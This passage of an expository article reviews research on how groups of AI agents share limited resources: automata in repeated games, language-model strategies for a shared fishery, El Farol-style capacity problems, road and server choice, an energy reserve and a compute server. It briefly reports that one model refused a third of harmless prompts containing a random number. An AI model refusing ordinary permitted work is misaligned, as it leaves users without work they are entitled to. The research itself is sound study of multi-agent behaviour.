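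Simulated evolution supports this distinction. In *Finite Automata Play Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Information Processing Costs*, automata start out mostly hostile and evolve to cooperate. Penalizing automata for their size destroys this cooperation, but penalizing them for switching between states does not. Two tit-for-tat automata that are cooperating never switch states, so they never incur the switching penalty.

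Rubinstein's result also depends on how the players choose their machines. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) derived strong conditions that equilibria must meet in other two-player games when players prefer simpler machines. But *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) proved that if using more memory lowers a player's payoff and players may choose between machines at random, every outcome the folk theorem allows is possible again.

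A more general objection is that a suitable choice of penalties for complexity turns any computable behaviour into an equilibrium, as Halpern and Pass acknowledge. A theory that explains cooperation by such penalties therefore needs independent evidence of how large they are.

### Strategies written by language models

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had language models write strategies for three games, one of which involves a shared resource. They have in mind assistants that act for many different users and may, for example, draw on the same online service. These assistants decide too quickly for anyone to approve each action, but a person could approve a strategy beforehand.

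The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Each described a strategy in words, then translated it into a Python program. Willis and colleagues asked for either a selfish or a collective strategy, using four different words for each attitude, such as "opportunistic" or "altruistic". They collected 512 programs per model and attitude for each game, 9,216 in all. The models never saw a game in progress, so the researchers could run large groups without asking a model for every move.

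Each game lasts 20 rounds. In the shared-resource game, an agent either restrains itself or harvests intensively, which brings in twice as much. A program can use the current stock, the number of rounds and the whole history of the game. It sees how many others restrained themselves in each past round but not which ones, and the agents cannot communicate. Write S for the stock, K for its capacity and n for the number of agents. A restrained agent takes S/(2n) and an intensive one S/n. If m agents restrain themselves, the stock left after the harvest is

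R = Sm/(2n),

and the next round starts with

R + 2R(1 − R/K), or K if that is smaller.

The stock starts at its capacity, which Willis and colleagues set at 4n. If all agents restrain themselves, each takes 2 units and regrowth replaces the whole harvest.

Suppose only one agent harvests intensively in the first round. With four agents and a capacity of 16, it takes 4 units instead of 2, and the 6 units left in the resource grow to 13.5. With 64 agents and a capacity of 256, it also takes 2 extra units, but the 126 left grow to about 254. If everyone then restrains themselves until the stock recovers, each agent, including the one that took more, loses 0.70 units of later harvest in the small group and only 0.03 in the large one, which hardly anyone would notice. The other agents' combined loss is about 2 units in both cases.

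Even four selfish agents would empty the resource in round 1 if they reasoned by backward induction. In the last round everyone should harvest intensively, as a planner would too, because leftover stock is worth nothing. In round 19 an agent that restrains itself at full stock gives up 2 units and gets back at most 1.4 in round 20, whatever the others do. Each earlier round presents the same choice once everyone expects the next to exhaust the stock. By emptying the resource in round 1, each agent would get 4 units, compared with 42 under the best joint plan.

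Neyman's limit does not prevent defection in the final round, because the programs can count rounds. Willis and colleagues found that selfish programs were much more likely to defect in that round. In theory, writing a strategy in advance also rules out no strategies, since game theory already defines a strategy as a complete plan for every situation. In practice, a model may write a program that does not cover some situation, and the program then responds badly or not at all.

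Willis and colleagues also report from an informal reading that the models' programs for the shared resource based their decisions mainly on the current stock and much less on what others had done. Most were therefore close to Markov strategies, although the memory available to them allowed trigger strategies.

### Groups of selfish and collective programs

Willis and colleagues next mixed each model's selfish and collective programs in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with 200 random draws for every mix. They measured welfare efficiency, which runs from 0% for the lowest possible total reward to 100% for the highest. In the shared-resource game, these limits are 4 and 42 units per agent. A group that restrains itself in every round, including the last, scores 95%.

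With four agents, Gemini's programs did well in every mix, even when all of them were selfish. But in groups of 64, its collective programs reached only about 50% even with no selfish programs present. Claude's and GPT's collective programs kept welfare high at every group size when the group had no selfish programs. Welfare fell as the share of selfish programs rose, and in groups with a selfish majority it fell further the larger the group was. Claude's selfish programs harvested heavily at first but often cut back as the stock ran low.

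The collective instruction produced different levels of restraint in different models' programs. Willis and colleagues ran each program against all 5,461 possible histories of the others' choices in a four-player game of seven rounds. Averaged over these histories, GPT's collective programs chose restraint 67% of the time, Claude's 51% and Gemini's 33%. These averages count unlikely histories as much as likely ones, so they describe the programs better than they predict their play. When the prompt used the word "collective" itself, all three models' shared-resource programs were more similar to the selfish ones than when it used the other three cooperative words.

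### Which programs users copy

In the last experiment, users could change their minds. A simulated population of 512 users started with different models and attitudes. In each generation, the agents played in random groups, and every user then compared total payoffs with one other user. The chance of copying that user's model and attitude was

1/(1 + e^−(other's payoff − own payoff)),

with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. This is 50% if the two did equally well and stays between 27% and 73% however far apart they are, so selection works gradually. A user who switched received a new program of the chosen kind, and occasional random changes kept every kind available. The results are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs.

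| Game | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | Users with the collective attitude, groups of 4 | Users with the collective attitude, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |
| Public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |

In the public-good game, agents decide whether to contribute to a fund that doubles the contributions and divides the result equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes. For the shared resource, 91% corresponds to about 39 units per agent over twenty rounds, and 15% to about 10.

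A simpler version of the game shows why group size matters so much. Suppose every program either always restrains itself or always harvests intensively. The resource equations then give these totals after twenty rounds in a group of four:

| Restrained agents | Units for each restrained agent | Units for each intensive agent | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | – | 95% |
| 3 | 23.1 | 46.1 | 65% |
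| 2 | 6.2 | 12.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 4% |
| 0 | – | 4 | 0% |

Within any group, an intensive agent earns twice as much as a restrained one. But users compare payoffs across the whole population, and restrained agents are more often in groups that do well. If half of the population is restrained and groups form at random, restrained agents average 16.4 units and intensive ones 13.3. Imitation would then spread restraint until about 84% of the population practised it, at which point the two averages would be equal. Restraint would die out only if fewer than about 14% were restrained at the start. Biologists call this effect group selection, and Willis and colleagues suggest that it kept collective programs common in the small groups.

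In groups of 64 the effect disappears. Nearly every random group has about the same mix, so restrained agents are rarely grouped with more restrained agents than the others are. One more restrained agent raises everyone's harvest by about a tenth at most but gives up half of its own share. With half of the population restrained, restrained agents would average about 7 units and intensive ones about 13. Users who copy success therefore move to the selfish attitude at every mix, even though each move lowers the whole population's harvest. This happens even if everyone understands the game and can read the programs, as long as users choose programs by their payoffs.

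Collective programs were only partly responsible for the 91%, however. Gemini's programs made up 84% of the final population in groups of four, split almost evenly between the two attitudes. They spread partly because even the selfish ones did well in small groups. When Willis and colleagues made users respond more strongly to differences in payoff, welfare in these groups rose while the share of collective users fell, because Gemini spread further. In groups of 64, selfish programs from Claude were the most common at 38%, followed by selfish programs from GPT at 29%.

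The difference between small and large groups hardly changed when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four. The exact shares depended on how strongly users responded to payoffs, but larger groups remained at greater risk in every version.

### Reading a program before it runs

An advantage of fixing a program in advance is that people can inspect it. Willis and colleagues print the most typical selfish program that GPT wrote for the public-good game. It defects in the first and last rounds, cooperates only after at least half of the others have done so for two rounds, and defects permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half cooperated. A reader can work out that a group of copies would never cooperate. They all defect in round 1 and again in round 2, when they have only one round to go on. By round 3 each copy has seen two rounds without cooperation, so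 it defects permanently. This fits the results for GPT's selfish majorities, whose welfare was close to the lowest possible.

Reading a cooperative program can be more misleading. GPT's typical collective program cooperates as long as at least half of the group, including itself, did so in the last round. According to a comment in the code, it otherwise defects until cooperation recovers. But if fewer than half of a group of copies cooperate in any round, every copy defects in the next round, and cooperation never recovers. The fault comes from how the copies interact, so a reviewer who checked one program against its description could easily miss it. Running the program in groups of different sizes, as Willis and colleagues did, is a better test.

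The 15% comes from the imitation experiment, in which nobody reviewed the programs and rejected selfish ones. If only one developer rejected its selfish programs, the outcome might not improve much, because users could earn more by switching to another developer's selfish programs. A review would have to cover all the programs that share the resource. Even that might not be enough, since Gemini's collective programs did poorly in large groups with no selfish programs.

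The evidence for these dangers comes from a deliberately simple setting. Agents had two actions, could not talk and did not know who had done what. The models were small versions run with little reasoning, and the users cared only about payoffs. Willis and colleagues present their results as indications of risk and of differences between models, not as predictions about real deployments.

The experiment also does not show how fixing a strategy in advance affects cooperation, because it has no control group in which the same models choose freely each round. Rehm's lake also included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, but it can't serve as the control because its agents could talk, see each other's catches and choose any amount, and were not instructed to be selfish or collective. A proper comparison would give each model the same resource, instruction and information as its program, and ask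 it for a decision in every round.

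## Simple and adaptive agents that compete for a fixed capacity

The capacity of a wireless channel or a charging station refills every round, like the pool in the token game, so overuse harms only the current round and holding back saves nothing for later. The agents' problem is to settle who uses the resource in each round.

### The El Farol problem

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) gave the problem its standard form and named it after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide separately whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, and people know only how many came in past weeks. In the general version, N agents choose whether to use a resource of capacity C, and more than C requests overload it.

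Any forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because all 100 people go if they expect an empty bar and none go if they expect a crowd. Arthur therefore gave each simulated customer a different set of prediction rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and let each act on whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance went up and down, but its average always settled at 60. If most of the active rules predicted a crowd for a long time, few customers would come, and rules that predicted low attendance would prove more accurate.

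Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if all the agents shared the same set of rules. They would all find the same rule most accurate and follow it, so attendance would always be 0 or 100.

Limits on memory can produce a milder form of this crowding. Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, turned Arthur's problem into the minority game, where players choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible sequence of recent winning sides. With a memory of two rounds there are four such sequences and only 16 strategies, so in a group of 101 many players must hold the same ones. *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* reports that with short memories the numbers on each side vary far more than if players chose at random. The numbers vary least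 with a memory of six rounds, where players do better than chance, and approach the random level of variation as memory grows further. *Shedding light on El Farol* shows that these results also hold for the bar, where the best memory length rises with the logarithm of the number of customers.

### What coin flips achieve

Random choice is a natural benchmark because it needs no forecast. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, let each agent request access with probability C/N, so that average demand equals capacity. For seven agents and a capacity of 2, the probability is 2/7, and the chance of an overload is

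1 − [(5/7)⁷ + 7(2/7)(5/7)⁶ + 21(2/7)²(5/7)⁵] ≈ 0.32.

The three terms in brackets are the chances of zero, one and two requests. Even well-calibrated agents therefore overload the resource in about a third of rounds, because their independent choices sometimes coincide.

Correlation between the agents makes demand vary more. If each requests access with probability p and every pair of agents has correlation ρ, Mori and Johnson give the variance of total demand A as

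Var(A) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

In the example, the variance is 1.43 if the agents choose independently and 10 if they always choose alike. In the second case, all seven come in two rounds out of seven and nobody comes in the other five. Overloads become slightly rarer, at 29% of rounds, but each one exceeds the capacity by five requests. The average excess per round triples from 0.46 to 1.43, and the average idle capacity rises by the same amount. With four agents and a capacity of 2, perfect correlation also raises the share of rounds with an overload from 31% to 50%. Negative correlation has the opposite effect. Agents that take turns, as some did with the common signal in the simulated fishery, can fill the capacity exactly in every round.

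### Five levels of sophistication

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) tested whether more elaborate agents do better than coin flips. Seven agents competed for a capacity of 1 to 6. They ran on small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and were not given the capacity or the number of agents.

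Each model received the recent demand figures as a string of digits and predicted the next one. A program outside the agent then added up the probabilities that the model gave to the digits from 0 to C. The result, q, is the model's estimate of the chance that demand will fit within capacity. Each agent also had a disposition p between 0 and 1, and it requested access with probability

p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

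An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast, and an agent with p = 0 does the opposite. If q is 0.8, the first requests access 80% of the time and the second 20%. An agent with p = 0.5 requests access half the time, regardless of the forecast.

If demand was within capacity, agents that had requested access scored +1 and the others −1. If demand exceeded capacity, the scores were reversed.

| Level | Agents | What changes over time |
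|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin flips with probability C/N | Nothing |
| 2 | Identical models | Each agent's disposition |
| 3 | Different models, all following their forecasts | Nothing |
| 4 | Different models | Each agent's disposition |
| 5 | Different models that can sense each other's dispositions | Dispositions and group membership |

Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 and simulated the others for 500 rounds from 20 random starts. The curves crossed where capacity was about half the number of agents. Below that point, the coin-flippers overloaded the resource least and level 2 did worst. At capacities of 4 or more, levels 4 and 5 did best and eventually had almost no overloads. The curves crossed at about the same point with 11 and 15 agents.

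At level 5 the agents usually split into three followers, three opponents and one agent on its own. Johnson attributes the results to whether such groups fit within the capacity. As a rough measure of variance, he adds up the squares of the group sizes, which gives 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 for this split and 7² = 49 if all seven agents move together. Forming groups limits how many agents can move together. With 15 agents, forming groups lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 6 but raised it by 8.9 points at a capacity of 10.

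Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two chargers should give all the cars the same cheap software, but that with five chargers it should invest in diverse models that adapt.

### Is intelligence to blame?

The comparison favours the coin-flippers, because setting their probability to C/N requires knowing the capacity and the number of agents, and the agents at higher levels know neither. The outside program does use C to calculate q, but the formula does not make average demand match capacity.

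At levels 4 and 5, the formula tends to hold demand near half the group. The dispositions start evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. If all the models made the same forecast, the average probability of requesting access would be one half, whatever the forecast or capacity, and expected demand would be 3.5. A split into three followers, three opponents and one undecided agent gives the same figure. Johnson reports that average demand at level 5 stays around 3 to 4 even when capacity is larger.

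Seven fair coins also have an average demand of 3.5. The table compares them with Johnson's calibrated coins. It also shows how many agents score +1 when demand just fits and when it is one too high.

| Capacity | Overload, probability C/N | Overload, fair coins | Winners if demand equals capacity | Winners if demand is one higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 32% | 77% | 2 | 4 |
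| 3 | 35% | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 36% | 23% | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 36% | 6% | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 34% | 1% | 6 | 0 |

The curves for the two kinds of coin cross between capacities of 3 and 4, where Johnson's curves also cross, although neither kind learns, forecasts or forms groups. At a capacity of 1, the fair coins overload the resource 94% of the time, close to the 91.5% that Johnson measured at level 5. Average demand that doesn't adjust to capacity can therefore produce most of the crossover.

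Correlation may still explain some of the differences between levels, but probably not in the way Johnson proposes. If average demand is already above capacity, making it steadier causes more overloads. With a capacity of 2, a demand that is always 3 or 4 causes an overload in every round, while agents that decide by flipping fair coins sometimes demand 2 or less. Lower variance alone therefore can't explain why forming groups helped when capacity was scarce, unless forming groups also changed average demand.

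The payoffs also reward overload when capacity is scarce. With two places, a round with two requests has two winners and a round with three has four. Agents that learned to maximise their score would have no reason to protect the resource. Johnson reports that some individuals profit even as the system fails, citing followers at level 5, which won 84.2% of rounds at a capacity of 1. But only 8.5% of rounds were free of overload, so about 90% or more of their wins came from staying away, which earned them points but not the resource.

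The higher levels also aren't more intelligent in the ordinary sense. At level 4 an agent adapts through small random changes to its disposition, and its model never changes. At level 5 a separate program sorts the agents into groups, and Johnson leaves open whether real devices would form groups on their own. He defends using small models because they are typical of what a car or medical monitor could run offline. That is a fair reason to study them, but the experiment doesn't compare more capable models with less capable ones.

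### Larger models at the bar

Mori and Johnson made that comparison with groups of three or four agents that knew the capacity and the group's size. When four agents competed for two places, those running on larger models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Those running on smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded it in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by flipping a coin, the expected rate would be 31.25%.

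The coin flips are again a demanding standard, because Mori and Johnson told the agents to maximise their own payoff. If the other three agents flip fair coins, an agent wins half the time by requesting access and one time in eight by holding back, so a selfish agent would request it. In the equilibrium where all four use the same probability, each requests access about 65% of the time and the resource is overloaded in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it slightly less often than that, and the larger ones clearly more often.

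It is uncertain whether model size caused the difference. Mori and Johnson caution that their 43 runs also varied the agents' assigned personalities and the method of adding randomness, and that these may not have been balanced between larger and smaller models. Personality had a very large effect. Three agents competing for one place overloaded it in 25% of rounds when told to be cautious, 70% when told to be contrarian, 81% when told to follow trends and 89% when told to be optimistic.

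The optimists overloaded the bar mainly because each of them nearly always went, which can happen even if agents choose independently. The measured correlations between agents were small in all four sets of runs. Mori and Johnson instead attribute the overloading to similar reasoning, which they say leads agents to make the same choices at the same time.

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 language-model agents could talk to one another. Mori and Johnson report that attendance hovered slightly above the threshold, so language models do not inevitably produce extreme overloads.

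### One warning for every driver

Agents can collectively waste capacity without oscillating. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT-5.4 Mini agents choose between two identical roads every day. A trip on a road used by n agents took 20 + 80n/50 minutes. The average trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and is expected to take 60.8 if each independently flips a coin. Each agent knew its own recent travel times, and in three of the four conditions all agents received the same daily broadcast.

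| Daily broadcast | Average travel time | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | Swung between roads, less widely |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes | Stayed near an even split |
| The tip, plus a warning that many others might follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% stayed on one road |

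The warning made agents expect a rush to the emptier road, so nearly all of them avoided that road and the rush never came. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched. The pattern still lasted for all 100 rounds of the longer runs. Unlike Arthur's customers, who abandoned rules that kept failing, these agents received the same warning every day and kept drawing the same wrong conclusion from it.

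Warning only some agents worked better than warning all or none of them. In groups of 20, travel time averaged 71 minutes when everyone received yesterday's travel times. It fell to 65 minutes when five agents received the tip and warning instead, because their caution offset the others' tendency to rush to the emptier road. When all 20 received the warning, it rose to 95 minutes.

Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also became more cautious but did not settle on one road. Groups of 20 people continued to split almost evenly between the roads when given the warning. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people's journeys averaged 44 minutes, and the agents' averaged 80.

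### A recovered server left half used

Accurate information about the resource can align agents' choices, as can a warning, which is a guess about what others will do. A second experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A had recovered from a failure and could take six jobs a round, but the status report was two rounds old and still showed it as down. Server B could take two jobs a round throughout.

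The agents first had to discover that server A had recovered. In controlled tests, agents running on GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried it unless their instructions explained that a failed server could recover. With that explanation, they missed far fewer deadlines.

Ezaki and colleagues then set up a final round with nine jobs left and showed every agent a record of one successful request at A. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

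min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

Seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight jobs. If all nine go to A, only six jobs are completed and B is idle. This is not an equilibrium, because an agent whose eight rivals all choose A has a two-thirds chance of a place there but would be certain of one at B. Nearly all the agents running on Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 went to A, so these groups completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's agents favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88 on average. Sol and Opus were allowed more reasoning than the other models, but this did not help their agents spread out.

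All nine agents had received the same prompt. A model turns a prompt into probabilities over its possible answers, so copies of one model with the same prompt share the same probabilities, though their answers can differ by chance. At best, each agent would choose A with a probability of about 74%, and the group would complete 7.40 jobs on average. Giving every agent the same new information may change this probability, but only for all of them at once. When Ezaki and colleagues revealed that nine agents were competing, Haiku still always chose A. Luna's agents chose it more often with one layout of the status report and less often with another.

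Giving each agent a different input can break this alignment. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to the prompts without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one.

| Model | Jobs completed, no number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
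| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

This is stronger evidence about correlation than either bar experiment provides. Across all groups, Ezaki and colleagues used the same prompts the same number of times in the last two columns and changed only how they grouped them. Sol's agents chose A 160 times out of 216 with common numbers and 158 times with different ones, so their average preference hardly changed. But with a common number, agents in the same group tended to make the same choice, and some groups sent most of their jobs to the small server.

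In an earlier test, Sol never chose server B when the number in its prompt was below 0.7 and usually chose it when the number was higher, so different numbers led its agents to choose different servers. Haiku ignored the numbers, and in a related test Opus refused a third of the prompts that contained one. Copies of a fixed model respond to a common signal in much the same way, whereas each learner in the simulated fishery could develop its own response.

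An explicit rule also helped Haiku. Ezaki and colleagues told agents with a number below 0.22 to use B and all others to use A. Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. They fell short of eight because the number of agents below 0.22 varied between groups. When the rule covered only the agents below 0.22 and the others could choose freely, Luna's result dropped from 6.25 to 5.25 jobs because too many of the others also chose B. Filling both servers every time would require someone to assign the jobs or the agents to take fixed roles.

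Whether crowding onto one server wastes anything depends on how much work is left. All the agents could choose A without losing a job if only six jobs remained, or if they had a second round to finish them. But when Ezaki and colleagues cut A's capacity to three, Luna's groups completed 4.71 jobs without the record of success and 3.75 with it.

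## Shared energy, compute and spending budgets

When agents overdraw an energy reserve that regrows from what is left, they have less to use later, as in a fishery. In the two-server experiment, by contrast, jobs lost in one round did not reduce what the servers could handle in the next. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, had language models share such a reserve. Unlike the agents at the GovSim lake, these models could not talk to each other and saw no record of past withdrawals, so they could not use trigger strategies.

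### Four users of one reserve

Four copies of one model act as electricity users. Each has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 kWh at night, 3 kWh of which are flexible. Even if each user stores all its surplus in its own battery, it is 2.75 kWh short every night, which leaves the group 11 kWh short.

An agent can close this gap by switching off flexible demand (curtailment) or by requesting energy from the shared reserve. It can also send part of its surplus to the reserve, but the transfer loses 5%, so the group gains nothing if the agent later draws the same energy out. When requests exceed the reserve, every agent gets the same fraction of its request, and the utility company supplies the rest at a high price.

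The reserve holds up to 60 kWh, starts at 30 and regrows logistically, by at most rK/4 per round when it is half full. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe scarcity by the ratio

ρ = demand on the reserve / peak renewal = 11/(rK/4),

which they varied by changing only the growth rate r. Heavy use and deep discharge also wear the reserve out and lower its capacity.

The prompt told each agent to keep its own electricity supply going throughout the run. It warned that heavy use of the reserve would reduce its future capacity for everyone, but did not ask agents to preserve the reserve. Each run lasted 24 rounds, though the agents did not know this. There were ten runs per model in each condition.

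The main measure is the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve closes below half its capacity each night, as a proportion of that half, averaged over the run. A gap of 0 means the reserve never closed below half, and a gap of 1 would mean it was empty throughout. The last two columns of the table show the gap for selfish optimisers with two discount factors γ, which have the same role as β in the fishing game.

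| Ratio of demand to peak renewal | Peak renewal, kWh | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Grok 4.3 | Selfish optimisers, γ = 0.90 | Selfish optimisers, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0 |
| 1.2, with fast renewal and higher demand | 13.50 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 | 0.193 | 0 |

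All three models kept the reserve healthy when demand did not exceed peak renewal, much as overload nearly disappeared in Johnson's simulations when capacity was ample. When demand was higher, they all drew the reserve down. With demand at 1.2 times peak renewal, the average reserve fell below half its capacity between the fifth and seventh rounds, and it became practically empty in 29 of the 30 runs. An empty reserve does not regrow by itself, and the agents never restored it.

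Each model's agents bought at least 93% of their utility energy in the second half of the run. Grok's agents emptied the reserve after about fourteen rounds, which left the group 11 kWh short on each of the last ten nights, or about 110 kWh in total. They bought only 28 kWh, so they must have covered most of the shortage by switching off flexible demand. If together they had switched off about 2 kWh a night from the start, they would have given up less than 50 kWh over the whole run and still had a reserve at the end.

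### Two benchmarks for the same reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks to find out whether the agents could have avoided depletion. In the first, a planner chooses one rule for all four users to maximise their total payoff. In the second, selfish optimisers each choose the rule that is best for themselves while the other three rules stay fixed. Each kWh bought from the utility lowers the payoff by 1, and each curtailed kWh lowers it by 0.5. A rule in either benchmark consists of three constant fractions, which set how much of its surplus a user contributes, how much of its flexible demand it curtails and how much of its remaining need it requests.

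With a discount factor of 0.95, the planner and the selfish optimisers both keep the reserve at or above half its capacity in every condition. At a ratio of 1.2, this requires each agent to curtail only about half a kWh a night, a loss of roughly 0.3 per round. Once the reserve is empty, an agent has to curtail 2.75 kWh, a loss of about 1.4. If no agent curtails before then, the reserve lasts until the fourteenth round. A loss fourteen rounds away counts for 49% of its full value with a discount factor of 0.95 but only 23% with 0.90. At 0.90, the planner still preserves the reserve, but the selfish optimisers empty it.

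Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore argue that the models behaved like impatient optimisers, and that self-interest alone does not explain the depletion. In the two main scarcity conditions, GPT's reserve gaps fall between those of selfish optimisers with discount factors of 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's between 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's close to 0.90.

The argument depends on which rules the benchmark allows. An agent that requests a constant fraction of its need asks for the same amount whether the reserve is full or nearly empty, so its rule works like a schedule of catches fixed in advance. In the fishing game, selfish countries limited to such schedules also followed the planner's path, but they overfished when each took a percentage of the stock, however patient they were. Selfish and patient users might do worse than the benchmark suggests if their rules could respond to the reserve's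 level. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation does not establish a Markov equilibrium and that the search for better rules was approximate.

### Impatience or no planning at all

The models' results also fit a simpler explanation, in which all four agents store their whole surplus, never curtail and request whatever they still need. Under the published equations, this routine gives reserve gaps of about 0.36 at a ratio of 1.1, 0.58 at 1.2 and 0.72 with fast renewal, close to the 0.355, 0.576 and 0.717 for Grok's agents. Those agents' requests in the first twelve rounds at a ratio of 1.2 averaged 1.11 times peak renewal, as the routine would also produce.

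Selfish optimisers with a discount factor of 0.90 reach nearly the same gaps as this routine in the first two conditions, presumably because they find no restraint worthwhile. With fast renewal, their gap is only 0.193, far below that of any of the three models, so an agent with a fixed degree of impatience would have held back more than the models did. Grok's results therefore look as if it made no trade-off between present and future, rather than a poor one.

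The routine also keeps the reserve above half its capacity for 24 rounds at ratios of 0.8 and 1.0, so the models' success at those ratios is not evidence of restraint. In a longer run at a ratio of 1.0, the routine would eventually empty the reserve, because wear lowers peak renewal from 11 kWh to about 10.6 kWh.

GPT and Gemini followed the routine less closely. At a ratio of 1.2, GPT's early requests were lower, at 1.04 times peak renewal. Gemini's were 1.48 times peak renewal, which suggests that its agents sent some of their surplus to the reserve and drew it out again at a loss. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that limited planning, a poor understanding of renewal or a failure to coordinate could each produce the depletion they observed, and that they cannot distinguish between these causes from the experiment. The discount factors describe the path of the reserve and do not measure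 how much a model values the future.

### A cap or a longer view

If the agents were impatient, persuading them to give later rounds more weight could save the reserve without limiting what they may take. The experiment included one related test, which let the models reason at greater length at a ratio of 1.2. Gemini's reserve gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's rose to 0.463 and Grok's to 0.581, but those two increases were small enough to be due to chance. The average reserve still fell below half its capacity for all three models. However, reasoning more is not the same as being more patient, and nobody told the agents to plan for any particular number of rounds.

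In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) varied the agents' planning horizon. Agents bid for shares of a fixed network capacity, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, both bid 0.5 in equilibrium. Each then gets half the capacity, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying. If both bid only 0.1, they get the same shares and each keeps 0.9.

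Agents told to consider only the current round settled at the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over several rounds changed their bids very slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. They cooperated reliably only when the prompt also included an explanation that lower bids would help everyone and a suggestion to match low bids and punish high ones. With more than two agents, they also had to see each other's individual bids, because seeing only the total did not bring them close to the best outcome. A longer horizon therefore helped mainly when agents also received a strategy and the information to carry it out, and the users of the energy reserve had neither. The bidding game's capacity was also the same in every round, so high bids could not deplete it.

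A cap would have worked in the energy experiment whatever the cause of the depletion. With a ratio of 1.2 and the wear that steady use causes, the reserve can supply about 2.2 kWh per agent each night. Limiting each agent's net withdrawal to that amount would preserve the reserve even if all four agents followed the no-planning routine. But whoever sets the cap has to know the renewal rate. At a ratio of 1.1 the right limit is about 2.4 kWh, which would eventually empty the reserve at 1.2. Agents that planned well could adjust to a change in renewal by themselves, but someone would have to revise a fixed cap.

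### Five services on one server

In the energy experiment, patient selfish agents had a reason to hold back. A server can allocate computing power in a way that removes this reason. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that produce images, text, video, code and speech on a server with a capacity of 20 teraflops, a measure of computing speed. In each of five rounds, every agent requests between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the total X is at most 20, all receive what they requested. If it is higher, an agent that requested x receives

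x(20/X)².

If every agent requests 4, each gets 4 and the server runs at full capacity. If one requests 8 while the others stay at 4, the requests total 24, and that agent gets 5.6 while the others get 2.8 each. If all five request 8, each gets only 2 and half of the server's capacity is wasted.

Under the formula, a selfish agent does best by requesting 8 whatever the others do. The reduction applies equally to everyone, so the agent always gains more from a larger request than it loses from its part of the reduction. The only equilibrium of a round is therefore for all five agents to request 8. The throttling rule does not deter overuse, even though it resembles a penalty for it.

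Huang and colleagues used three versions of the prompt, all of which told the agents to produce good work and to avoid throttling, so no agent was instructed to be purely selfish. One version put the quality of the agent's own work first, another put avoiding throttling first, and the third gave no order of priority. Every round, the agents also received a report of the computing power allocated and the losses from throttling.

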